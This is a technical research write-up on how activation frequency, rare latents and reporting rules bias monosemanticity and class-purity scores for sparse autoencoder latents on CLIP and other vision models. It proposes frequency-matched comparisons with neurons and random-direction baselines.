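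Rare latents affect other measures of selectivity differently. Class purity, the share of a latent's active images that belong to its most common class, is always 1 for a latent with one active image and at least 0.2 for a latent with five. Even a latent active on five unrelated images would therefore raise the average for the BatchTopK dictionary on CLIP whose average purity was 0.144. One advantage of the MS is that its expected value has no such bias.

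### Do rare latents reappear when training is repeated?

A latent can also have a high score in one training run and be absent from the next. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five BatchTopK dictionaries of 4,096 latents each on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, changing only the random seed. For each pair of dictionaries, they matched the latents one to one so that the matched directions were as similar as possible overall. The average similarity of matched directions, which they call stability, was only 0.16.

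They then ranked the latents by energy, meaning average activation over the whole dataset, zeros included. The top 512 latents held about 99% of the total energy and had a stability of 0.92. If the same latents stayed matched in both calculations, the other 3,584 must have had a stability of only about 0.05. This is probably because leaving out a latent that is active on a few images hardly changes the reconstruction error, so different runs can settle on different rare latents.

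A latent that is rarely but strongly active can have more energy than one that is often but weakly active, so energy is not a measure of activation frequency. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured frequency more directly, in 96 dictionaries trained on the language model GPT-2 with different seeds. Latents that reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that reappeared in at least 95%.

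Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, also found that the rarest latents tended to be unique to one run, and that wider dictionaries had less in common across runs. But quite a few of the latents without a counterpart were active more often than shared ones. Heavily used latents can also differ between runs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes five language models in which only 5–11% of the 50 most important latents reappeared, compared with 47–63% of the whole dictionary. In these models, most of the variance lies along a single direction, which each run divides among latents differently.

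A latent that fails to reappear in another run may still reflect something in the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that their unstable latents together covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run, though each run seems to divide that region differently. A reproducible region is not enough to show that an SAE has found CLIP's own concepts, because that claim is about individual latents.

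### How reporting rules change the average

Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 latents, scored on 50,000 images:

- 50 latents are active on 5,000 images each and score 0.05.
- 450 latents are active on 250 images each and score 0.40.
- 10 latents are active on two near-identical images each and score 1.00.
- 290 latents are active on five unrelated images each and score 0.01.
- 200 latents are dead.

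| Rule | Latents counted | Average MS | Best MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count dead latents as 0 | 1,000 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Leave out dead latents | 800 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Require at least 16 active images | 500 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Weight each latent by its number of active images | 800 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

These averages are all valid, but they measure different things. Counting dead latents as 0 penalises a dictionary for unused width, while leaving them out describes a typical working latent. Requiring latents to be active on a minimum number of images restricts the average to those with reliable scores. Weighting by use describes a latent chosen by picking a random image and then one of its active latents. None of these rules would change the score of CLIP's neurons, because every neuron is active on every image. The average latent would therefore score between 12 and 27 times as high as the average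 neuron, depending only on the rule.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues use two of these rules in one paper. They exclude dead latents when averaging class purity but include them when averaging the MS. Their training term for raising the MS also excludes inactive latents. In one dictionary for SigLIP2, the strongest version of this term left nearly 40% of the latents with a score of 0, which an average over active latents alone would not show.

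A minimum number of active images is useful only if it applies to the images used to compute the score. Pach and colleagues instead applied theirs to training images, requiring 16 in their check for duplicates. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, required at least 8 active images in each of two sets of 500, one for making predictions and one for testing them. Li removed a latent from DINOv2 or SigLIP and compared the effect with that of removing its match from another run's dictionary. The effects were nearly the same for 12% to 70% of matched pairs, depending on the model, layer and width. So even latents that are active on at least 1.6% of images can be specific to one run.

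### Rare latents and rare concepts

Filtering out rare latents can remove meaningful ones, because some concepts are rare. Papadimitriou and colleagues found many low-energy latents with a clear subject, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts, but they advise caution because these latents are unstable. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* gives a more precise example.

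This 2025 paper reports no correlation between how often a latent is active and how well a description of it predicts its activity. One of its clearest latents, for a raised half of the diaphragm, is active on only 159 of 500,000 samples, yet its description predicts its activity with an F1 score of 0.97.

That frequency, 0.03%, is slightly below the average in the widest dictionary on CLIP's output projection. On 50,000 samples the latent would be active about 16 times, so whether it met a minimum of 16 would depend largely on chance. Not every rare latent is this clear. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined latents active on less than 0.1% of images in a smaller CLIP model. It found some distinct concepts in layers 3 and 9 but many ambiguous latents in layers 5 and 7.

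A larger image set could separate the two kinds. A latent active on 2 of 50,000 images would be active on about 51 of 1.28 million if its frequency stayed the same, which gives 1,275 pairs instead of one. If it had scored 1.00 only because its two images were near-identical photographs, that pair would add less than 0.001 to the new score, which would be around 0.0135 if the other images were unrelated. A latent that really responds to yaks would keep a high score. Splitting the validation set in half would not work for a latent active on only two images, because each half would contain only about one of them.

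ImageNet's training set is the right size for this test, but it is a poor choice because the dictionaries were trained on each of its images about 320 times, so a rare latent may have adapted to a few particular pictures. A new set of images would avoid this if it contained enough examples of the rare concept. To test a single latent, it may be easier to collect a hundred new photographs of yaks and a hundred of other cattle, and see which ones activate the latent.

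## What remains when neurons and latents are active equally often?

A brief search found no published comparison that matches CLIP's neurons and latents in number, L0 and activation frequency and also excludes very rare latents. The closest comparisons use the same number of top images for every unit. They favour the latents, but one relies on a single researcher's impression, and another compares a layer of about a thousand neurons with a dictionary of 30,000 latents. A comparison that met all the conditions above would not require any new training.

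### A matched comparison, step by step

If a latent is active on a share p of images, we can make each neuron active on the same share and then see whether the latent's images or the neuron's have more in common.

1. **Split the images.** One half of ImageNet's validation set serves to choose thresholds and the other to compute scores. The training images are less suitable because the dictionaries learned from them.
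2. **Measure p** for the latent on the first half.
3. **Take each neuron in both signs.** A neuron with values x gives two units, x and −x, so the 768 coordinates of the output projection become 1,536 units.
4. **Choose a threshold t** for each signed neuron, such that its value exceeds t on a share p of the first half.
5. **Subtract t and set negative results to zero.** The new activation is max(x − t, 0).
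6. **Score the latent and the neurons** on the second half, after checking that their frequencies are still close.
7. **Compare averages within frequency bins**, such as 0.1–0.2%, 0.2–0.4% and so on.

The bins show whether the gain depends on activation frequency, and they also reduce the number of scores to compute. Matching every latent in a dictionary of 12,288 with every signed neuron would take 18.9 million scores, while using one threshold per signed neuron in each of ten bins takes 15,360.

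Both signs of each neuron need to be scored because a neuron's sign is arbitrary. Both scores should count towards the neurons' average, since keeping only the better one would give each neuron two chances at a high score. SAEs also represent both signs of some directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied latents in language models that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Many came in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so the dictionary uses two latents for one line.

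Matching activation frequency makes c roughly equal for the two units in the formula MS ≈ ‖**h** + c**r**‖², so any difference in score must come mainly from **r**, which describes how a unit's activation relates to image content. At an activation frequency of 1%, the neuron with 500 coherent images would score 0.8 instead of 0.0137.

The match in c is only rough because c also depends on how evenly a unit's activation is spread over its active images. If a unit is active on m images, and its activation on them has a standard deviation of s times its mean, the effective number of images is m / (1 + s²). A neuron with bell-shaped activations and a threshold at 1% is active on 500 of 50,000 images, but its effective number is about 270 because most of these images lie just above the threshold. A latent equally active on 500 images has an effective number of 500. Repeating the comparison with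 every active image given a weight of 1 would show how much this matters.

Matched scores let us split the gap between latents and neurons in each bin into a part due to activation frequency and a part due to the SAE's choice of directions. Suppose the latents in a bin average 0.20 and the neurons average 0.0135 before matching and 0.08 after. Frequency then accounts for 0.08 − 0.0135, or about 0.07, and the choice of directions accounts for the other 0.12. Testing random directions with the same threshold would show how much of the 0.08 any direction would get.

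Matching frequencies does not automatically match L0. If each of the 1,536 signed neurons is active on 2.6% of images, an image has 40 active units on average, twice as many as in the equal-width dictionary with K = 20. Choosing one sign per neuron at random reduces the average to 20.

### What simpler schemes leave uncontrolled

| Scheme | What it makes equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
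| Threshold each neuron at the latent's frequency | number of active images, unit by unit | spread of activation over those images, L0 |
| Keep the K largest neurons on each image | L0 and, at equal width, average frequency | frequency of individual units |
| Score the top 16 images of every unit | number of images scored | share of each unit's active images that the 16 represent |
| Regress the score on log frequency | nothing, unless the frequencies overlap | everything the fitted line gets wrong |

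Using the top 16 images is the easiest of these, and it gives every score the same number of pairs. But for a latent active on 1,300 images, the top 16 are the strongest 1.2%, while for one active on exactly 16, they are all its active images, even the weakest. This makes the test harder for the rare latent. Latents active on fewer than 16 images are excluded.

A regression looks attractive because it uses every unit and needs no thresholds. One would fit

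score = α + β × (1 for a latent, 0 for a neuron) + γ × log p

and read β as the gain at equal frequency. The trouble is that neurons are active on all images and most latents on less than 10%, so there is no frequency at which the data contain both. The result depends on extending a line far beyond the latents.

The averages that *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* gives for four values of K show how misleading it can be to extrapolate a regression from latents to neurons. They run from 0.37 at a frequency of 0.12% to 0.07 at 6.5%, and a straight line fitted to all four reaches −0.12 at 100%. Neurons score 0.0135, so the regression would imply that they are *more* selective than latents at equal frequency, by about 0.13. Counting only a neuron's positive values lowers its frequency to about 50%, which is still far outside the range of the four averages.

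Using a separate threshold for each unit does not necessarily equalise frequencies either. Filus and Pokuciński count a latent as active when it exceeds its own mean on the training data. Under this rule, a neuron whose activations follow a bell curve would be active on half of all images. If the mean includes zeros, a latent that is zero on 99% of images has a mean close to zero, so it would be active on nearly all of the remaining 1%.

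### Class purity has a ceiling

Class purity is the share of a latent's active images that belong to their most common class. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so a latent active on m > 50 images has a purity of at most 50/m. The maximum is 0.5 for 100 images, 0.1 for 500 and 0.001 for a neuron that is active on all 50,000. Above 50 images, two units with different frequencies therefore have different maximum scores regardless of what they respond to.

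Dividing purity by its ceiling gives recall, which also depends on how often a unit is active. If n of the m active images belong to the main class, the result is (n/m) / (50/m) = n/50, the share of the class that activates the unit. A unit active on every image has a recall of 1 and a purity of 0.001, while a unit active on one image has a recall of 0.02 and a purity of 1. Two units that are active equally often have the same ceiling, so a difference in their purity is easier to interpret.

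The dictionaries that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained show how much the ceiling matters. All have 8,192 latents, and the TopK and BatchTopK ones use k = 64. If 64 latents are active on each image, the average latent is active on 50,000 × 64 / 8,192 = 391 images, which gives a purity ceiling of 0.128. Yet the mean purity on CLIP is higher, at 0.144 for the BatchTopK dictionary and 0.159 for the TopK dictionary.

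Both figures are possible because latents differ in frequency. If half of them were active on 50 images and the other half on about 730, the average would still be about 391, but the ceilings would be 1 and 0.07, and the mean ceiling would be 0.53. Rare latents raise the mean ceiling by more than frequent ones lower it. A mean purity of 0.144 is therefore low compared with what skewed frequencies allow, but how low depends on the frequency of each latent, which the paper doesn't report.

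The figure of 391 also depends on what k means. For TopK, the paper specifies exactly 64 active latents per image. For BatchTopK, it describes keeping the top 64 activations per batch of 2,048 images. Taken literally, that is one active latent for every 32 images, far too few for a useful reconstruction. The intended value is probably 64 per image on average, as in Bussmann and colleagues' original method.

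### MonoLoss raises both scores, perhaps partly through rarity

MonoLoss is a training term equal to one minus the mean MS of the latents active in a batch. It is multiplied by a weight and added to the loss. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in this term. On photographs from Open Images, the term raised the mean MS of the BatchTopK dictionary on CLIP from 0.361 to 0.514, and R² fell by less than one percentage point. For a vision transformer trained to classify images, the mean MS on ImageNet rose from 0.245 to 0.646, but reconstruction worsened more than it did for CLIP.

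The table shows mean class purity on ImageNet's validation set, without and with MonoLoss.

| Encoder | BatchTopK | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.144 → 0.462 | 0.159 → 0.251 | 0.208 → 0.446 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.233 → 0.326 | 0.340 → 0.416 | 0.249 → 0.337 |
| Supervised ViT-L/16 | 0.152 → 0.723 | 0.128 → 0.431 | 0.287 → 0.609 |

JumpReLU dictionaries learn a separate threshold for each latent, so training can make a latent rarer simply by raising its threshold.

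MonoLoss optimises the MS directly, so a higher MS is no longer independent evidence that the latents are better. Purity is a more independent check, because MonoLoss doesn't use class labels. But both scores can rise when a latent stops responding to images outside its concept, and neither falls if it also stops responding to most images of that concept.

The ceiling on purity implies that many latents in the improved CLIP dictionary must be fairly rare. A latent active on at least 391 images can have a purity of at most 0.128, so the mean can be 0.462 only if at least 38% of the active latents are active on fewer images. They did not necessarily become rarer, since a few very active latents could have put most of the others below the average from the start.

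The TopK results are a partial control. Every image has exactly 64 active latents with or without MonoLoss, so the average frequency over the whole dictionary cannot fall, though some latents can become active less often if others become active more often. TopK has the smallest gain in all three rows of the table, which is consistent with part of the gain in the other dictionaries coming from lower frequency. This evidence is weak, though, because the weight on the MonoLoss term also differed greatly between types of dictionary.

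They also report weighted purity, which counts each image in proportion to the latent's activation. A latent active on 391 images can have a weighted purity above 0.128 if it activates most strongly on its main class. For BatchTopK on CLIP, weighted purity rose from 0.217 to 0.539, so the improvement isn't limited to the latent's weakest responses. Like ordinary purity, weighted purity can rise when a latent is active on fewer images.

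The clearest sign of a change in frequency comes from fine-tuning. The unit trained with MonoLoss was active on 73 CIFAR-10 images, while the ordinary unit, trained without it, was active on 2,837, about 39 times as many. A matched comparison would keep only the ordinary unit's 73 strongest images. If those also showed a single class, MonoLoss would have done little more than raise the threshold. The published description covers the ordinary unit's strongest, middle and weakest images together, so it doesn't show whether the strongest 73 share a class.

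Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues ran into a related problem when they applied MonoLoss directly to a network's last layer. The network overfitted to a fixed subset of images, which kept its score high. They inserted an extra linear layer before the classifier and applied MonoLoss there instead. With this setup, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.34% to 80.93% at the best MonoLoss weight.

### Other measures depend on frequency in other ways

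The direction of the bias varies. Dreyer and colleagues measure clarity, the visual similarity of the 20 images that activate a latent most strongly. In their CLIP dictionaries, latents that were active more often had somewhat higher clarity. They note that this contradicts the common assumption that sparsity promotes interpretability.

Part of the correlation may come from using the same number of top images for every latent. With 30,000 latents and 64 active per image, the average latent is active on about 2,700 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, so its top 20 are the strongest 0.7%. For a latent active on only 20 images, the top 20 also include its weakest responses. Clarity correlated much more strongly with how active the latents were on their top images (0.75), which also suggests that weak responses lower the score.

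Filus and Pokuciński's Tversky Monosemanticity Score favours dense units, because images share more of them by chance. It assumes that images which activate a selective latent should also share other active latents. For example, images that activate a latent for bird wings often activate latents for beaks and feathers too. The Tversky index compares two sets by what they share, what only the first contains and what only the second contains. If these three parts have equal weight, and each unit is independently active on a share q of images, the expected overlap between two images is about q / (2 − q). That is 0.013 for a frequency of 2.6%, but 0.33 for neurons that are each active on half of the images. Neurons that are not matched to latents on activation frequency could therefore look more coherent only because they are active more often.

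### Evidence from equal numbers of top images

The human study by Pach and colleagues showed participants the 16 images that activated each unit most strongly, for neurons as well as latents, but it doesn't report a separate comparison of the two. Its SigLIP units were all latents, so it contains no such comparison within SigLIP.

Dreyer and colleagues come closer. They counted distinct concept labels for CLIP's neurons as well as for SAE latents, basing each label on the images that activate a unit most strongly. The SAE produced the most diverse and specific set of labels. Using top images removes most of the neurons' disadvantage in the MS, since their moderate responses no longer count. But the SAE had far more units, and even with equal numbers, the count would measure variety more than selectivity, because unselective units could still each get a different label.

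The researcher who trained the early CLIP dictionary from 2024 also looked at the images that most strongly activated individual MLP neurons. All the neurons appeared polysemantic, typically combining three or four unrelated things, and all were much less interpretable than the latents. Hidden units of an MLP have a privileged basis, so they are a stronger baseline than the residual stream coordinates in Pach's comparison. If the observation is right, neurons are not less interpretable just because of dense activity or arbitrary axes.

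However, this comparison is one person's informal judgement, with no scores, no second rater and no attempt to hide which images came from neurons. Most latents in that dictionary also belonged to the ultra-rare cluster, whose images looked random, so the comparison must refer to the minority of better latents. A simple blind repeat would ask people how many subjects they see in each of a shuffled set of 16-image grids, where each grid comes from one randomly chosen MLP neuron or latent. Latents active on too few images would be left out.

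Together, these results make it more likely than not that latents keep some advantage over neurons at equal frequency. They don't show how large that advantage is, or how the coordinates of the output projection, for which the published gap is so large, would compare with latents at equal frequency.

### Is matching fair?

A thresholded neuron and a latent are equally artificial, since CLIP computes neither. CLIP's later layers receive a neuron's full value, including the moderate and negative values that matching removes. In Pach's dictionaries, a latent at test time is a weighted sum of all the neurons, minus a threshold estimated separately for each latent, with negative results set to zero. Once the neuron has a threshold too, the main difference left is the direction in activation space that each unit measures, which SAE training is supposed to improve. For questions about what CLIP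 itself does with a neuron, such as how CLIP's output changes when one removes the neuron, the full value is the right one to use.

Strong activations can also look interpretable when weaker ones do not. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) notes that early work on language models found latents especially interpretable in the highest quantiles of their activation. The polar-bear latent shows the same pattern in CLIP.

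This is a good reason not to rely on the top 16 images alone. It applies less to frequency matching, which keeps every image that activates the latent, however weakly, and the same number of images for the neuron. But matching hides the rest of the neuron's activity, so a report should list the neuron's original score, its matched score and the latent's score. It could also raise both thresholds together, so that the activation frequency falls from the latent's original frequency to a tenth of it, and plot the scores. If the neuron reached the latent's score only at the strictest threshold, the concept would be limited to the neuron's most extreme values.

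People could also judge the whole range. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* defines a latent as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively, even without putting it into words, and so tell activating examples from non-activating ones. Annotators could study some of a unit's active images and then sort new images into active and inactive. At matched frequencies, neurons and latents would be tested on the same mix of the two.

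The most serious objection to matching on activation frequency is that sparsity may be part of what makes latents useful. SAE training deliberately makes units activate rarely. If this is one way the SAE produces selective units, matching removes part of the benefit along with the confound. Statisticians call this controlling for a mediator, a variable through which the treatment has its effect.

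Whether this is a mistake depends on the claim. Someone who wants units that are easy to label should count the whole gain and look at the unmatched scores. But if thresholded neurons did as well, they could get selective units without training anything, though the reconstruction would be much poorer. The claim that SAEs find better *directions* should be tested with the matched score, because a threshold can make any neuron sparse.

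A latent can also be meaningful without being sparse. When Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of the dense latents from the activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE, hardly any dense latents appeared. Removing the subspace of equally many sparse latents did not have this effect. The dense latents therefore seem to reflect something in the model rather than a flaw in SAE training. Some tracked the position of a token in its sentence or paragraph, and one pair closely tracked the uncertainty of the model's next-word prediction. If CLIP has similar signals, a measure that favours rarely active units would count them as failures. Matching activation frequencies would not fix this, because a signal that matters on every image may have no meaningful top 1%.

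### Reanalysing the human study

The preprint by Pach and colleagues describes three files of data from the human study. One lists the 1,000 pairs of units with the annotators' choices and each unit's MS. Another lists the 16 training images that the annotators saw for each unit. The third contains each unit's activations on all 50,000 validation images. Together, these files would allow three new tests.

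The simplest comparison uses only the 16 images in each unit's grid. The average DINOv2 similarity across their 120 pairs depends neither on how often the unit is active nor on its weaker responses. Comparing this average for neurons and latents would give the first published result for CLIP's output that uses top sets of equal size and the same similarity measure as the MS.

With the full activations, one can run the matched comparison itself. Even without labels, neurons are easy to recognise because they take negative values, while latents are exactly zero on most images. The dictionaries in the study have an expansion factor of 4, and their average latent is active on about 320 validation images. One would set thresholds on each neuron's positive and negative activations to match this frequency, then compute its MS from the images that pass. This also requires DINOv2 embeddings of the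 validation images, which anyone can compute.

The annotators' choices can then show which version of the score is closer to human judgement. When a pair contains a neuron and a latent, the ordinary MS nearly always favours the latent, since all neurons score about 0.01. If annotators sometimes chose the neuron, the matched MS should predict those choices better. If they almost never did, even when the latent had a modest MS, density alone would not explain the neurons' low scores.

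The sample is biased towards high-scoring latents, because the team chose pairs to cover large differences in MS. A difference of 0.8 requires a latent that scores at least 0.8, whereas the average in the Matryoshka dictionary of this width is 0.23. To estimate the average gain, it would be safer to take only the neurons from the files and score every latent with the released dictionary weights. The neurons may be a fairer sample, because their scores are so similar that choosing pairs by MS could hardly have favoured one over another.

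## Do random directions and partly random dictionaries look interpretable too?

Some of them do. In one experiment on a language model, a dictionary had a random encoder that stayed fixed during training, yet about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on an automated interpretability test, where guessing scores 0.5 and fully trained dictionaries average 0.90. So training helps, but a latent's clear subject doesn't prove that it was learned. For CLIP, nobody appears to have scored random directions at the same activation frequency as latents. A rough calculation suggests that they would score well above the neurons' 0.0135 if they were active on few enough images.

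### Why a random direction can look selective

A random direction v gives each image a single number, x·v, where x is the image's activation vector. Images with similar vectors get similar numbers whatever v is. So if one koala image ranks near the top, other koala images probably do too, even though v is random.

Suppose there are 1,000 classes of 50 images each, as in ImageNet's validation set. Suppose also that, after subtracting the mean, all activation vectors have the same length, and that the cosine similarity between two images is 0.8 if they belong to the same class and 0 otherwise. In units of the standard deviation of x·v, the class averages of x·v along a random direction v then follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of √0.8, or 0.89. The images of a class scatter around their average with a standard deviation of √0.2, or 0.45. The highest of the 1,000 class averages is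 typically about 2.9, and the second highest is about 2.6.

Of the 16 strongest images, about 8 would then come from the highest class and 3 from the second. Of the strongest 500, only about 45 would come from the highest class. A person who saw only the top 16 could easily think the direction stood for one concept, even though the top 500 would look like a mixture.

The same model gives a rough MS for random directions with a threshold. The table assumes that two images of the same class have a similarity of 0.8 in the reference encoder, all other pairs average 0.0135, and every active image has equal weight.

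| Active images out of 50,000 | MS if CLIP's similarity within a class is 0.8 | MS if it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (0.16%) | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 500 (1%) | 0.04 | 0.02 |

In the Matryoshka dictionary with expansion factor 16 on CLIP's output projection, the average latent is active on about 80 images and the average score is 0.19, so random directions could come fairly close to that score if CLIP places images of a class close together. In the equal-width dictionary, the average latent is active on about 1,300 images and the average score is 0.16, which random directions would be much less likely to approach. The model behind the table leaves out similarities between classes, such as those among ImageNet's more than 100 dog classes, so a real random direction might score higher than the table suggests.

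As with neurons, the baseline score depends on the reference encoder. Filus and Pokuciński measured an average similarity between images of 0.52 for a base-sized CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another model of images and text) and 0.07 for DINOv3. A unit that responds to images at random would get roughly these scores on average.

### Two early results on vision models

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared units with random directions in a handwritten-digit classifier and in AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs. For each unit or direction, they collected the images that produced the highest values, using images the network had not trained on. The collected images looked coherent for both units and random directions. In the digit classifier, for example, one unit responded to a round lower stroke and one random direction to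 a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the units were no better than a random basis for inspecting what the network represents.

The evidence was a few grids that the researchers judged by eye, without scores or independent raters. They also noted that top images do not explain how a network behaves on the rest of its inputs.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion with a measure that includes many more responses. Their images were labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and parts of objects. For each unit in a convolutional layer, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at 0.5% of image locations. They then compared the region above the threshold with the region that shows each concept. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A unit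 counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04.

They applied this to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, then rotated the layer's activations at random and repeated the measurement. After the rotation, 80% fewer distinct concepts had a detector. Smaller rotations reduced the number by less. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets in a longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, and the number of concepts with a detector fell in both.

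A rotation doesn't remove any information. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers of a scene classifier, its accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones.

This experiment controls for several of the confounds in the CLIP comparison, because both sides have 256 units and the threshold makes all of them active equally often. The difference must therefore come from the directions, although a count of distinct concepts is also lower when several units detect the same thing.

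Both findings can be true because a unit's top few images can be coherent while the rest of its strong responses are not. In the layer that Zhou and colleagues rotated, the best head detector had top images that looked highly consistent, but it matched heads less well over the whole dataset than an original unit did. The rotated layer still had about a fifth as many detected concepts as the original, so some random directions pass even the stricter test.

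The AlexNet result probably doesn't apply to the CLIP neurons in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. Those neurons are coordinates of the residual stream and the output projection, which lack the privileged basis that probably helps AlexNet's units, so they may score much like random directions. If they scored clearly higher than random directions at the same activation frequency, that would be evidence that the axes are less arbitrary than the rotation argument implies.

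### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether a dictionary still does well when part of it stays random. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted variants with the same starting weights, data and settings.

- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent's direction in the decoder is a random vector that never changes. The encoder learns when to activate it.
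- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. If a training step takes one further away, the program moves it back.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions are random and never change. Training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The frozen encoder is the closest to a set of random directions with thresholds, because training doesn't change what each latent responds to.

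The main tests use activations from layer 12 of the language model Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries with 73,728 latents, an expansion factor of 32. For the BatchTopK and JumpReLU types, the researchers matched the variants at five levels of L0 between 80 and 320. At an L0 of 160, the average activation frequency is 0.22% in every variant. So, unlike the CLIP comparison with neurons, this comparison holds the number of units, L0 and average frequency constant.

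For the interpretability test, they drew 200 latents at random from each dictionary with an L0 of 160. They excluded latents active on fewer than one in a million tokens, which made up at most about 1% of the latents in any variant. GPT-4o-mini described each latent from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most. A second copy of the model used the description to judge which of 100 new passages activated the latent. Half of them did, and the score is the share of passages it judged correctly.

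BatchTopK latents scored 0.90 on average after full training and 0.88 with a soft-frozen decoder (0.87 in the abstract). With a frozen random encoder, roughly 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Luck can't explain that many, because guessing on 100 passages gives a standard deviation of only 0.05. But most latents scored lower, so this variant doesn't match a trained dictionary.

The table gives the other results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs.

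| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For JumpReLU dictionaries, the paper reports an explained variance (R²) of 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder. Explained variance measures reconstruction, so these figures don't show how interpretable the latents are.

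The probing test uses the one latent, out of 73,728, that best predicts a property of a text, such as its language or whether a review is positive. Guessing scores 0.50. With so many latents to choose from, even a random dictionary could contain a good predictor by chance. The interpretability test avoids this problem by drawing latents at random.

In the editing test, the researchers replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". An ideal edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

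According to the abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but the scores it cites come from different variants. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on editing. No variant in the table matches the trained dictionary on every measure.

### How random is a soft-frozen dictionary?

A latent that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still rotate by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a latent can become strongly related to a feature and still satisfy the constraint.

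The researchers argue instead that the dictionary almost certainly cannot contain a given feature's exact direction, because they calculate that the chance of any latent starting within the permitted distance of that feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is correct, but a latent can be useful without pointing exactly along a feature.

In their own ablation, a dictionary with uniformly random decoder directions that cannot move explains 43% of the variance. Allowing each direction to move by up to 18 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.95) raises this to 69%, and allowing up to 37 degrees raises it to 79%.

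An ordinary dictionary may not move much further from its starting point. In one JumpReLU run without the constraint, explained variance had reached 0.82 after a tenth of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most decoder directions still had a similarity near 0.8 with their starting points. The researchers see this as a sign that SAEs succeed through small adjustments to random directions. The result also means that the constraint prevents little of what ordinary training does, so similar scores are unsurprising.

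The encoder matters even more for selectivity because it determines which inputs activate a latent. Both decoder variants train the encoder freely, so a latent with a random decoder direction can still learn to respond to one subject. Only the frozen-encoder variant tests whether latents look interpretable when their responses come from random directions.

### Where trained dictionaries do better

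The paper's appendix covers two more layers, one in Gemma and one in Llama 3 8B. Across all three layers, trained dictionaries had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, higher probing scores in 21 and higher editing scores in 20. These counts include frozen variants that used the less successful of two ways to draw the random vectors. But each comparison rests on three training runs, so a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good.

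Some of the ties also come from tests that barely distinguish the dictionaries. In layer 19 of Gemma, all the dictionaries, trained or frozen, have editing scores between 0.49 and 0.51. Probing separates them more clearly in that layer, where the trained BatchTopK dictionary scores 0.81, compared with 0.76 for the best frozen variant and 0.72 for the frozen encoder.

An earlier editing experiment found a much clearer advantage for dictionaries with trained decoders. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They tried to change a name, or the order of the names, by replacing only a few latents. Dictionaries trained on sentences of this kind did much better than ones trained on the same sentences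 with a frozen random decoder. But dictionaries trained on general text did only about as well as the frozen ones.

The limit on the number of latents may explain part of the difference between the two papers. Makelov and colleagues point out that editing becomes trivial if one changes many random features at once, because together they can reproduce almost any change. In *Sanity Checks*, a trained mask selects the latents to replace, and there is no such limit in the description of the test.

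Klotz and colleagues also tested CLIP latents on edited images. Trained latents reacted when an attribute was changed, while untrained ones hardly did. This is good reason to think training adds something real on CLIP, but it doesn't show how much of the gain in MS a random direction would also produce.

No one appears to have published a direct reply to *Sanity Checks*. The paper presents its results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs and doesn't conclude that SAEs fail. It supports this criticism with synthetic data with 3,200 known true features. When some features were much more common than others, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the common ones. TopK recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right directions.

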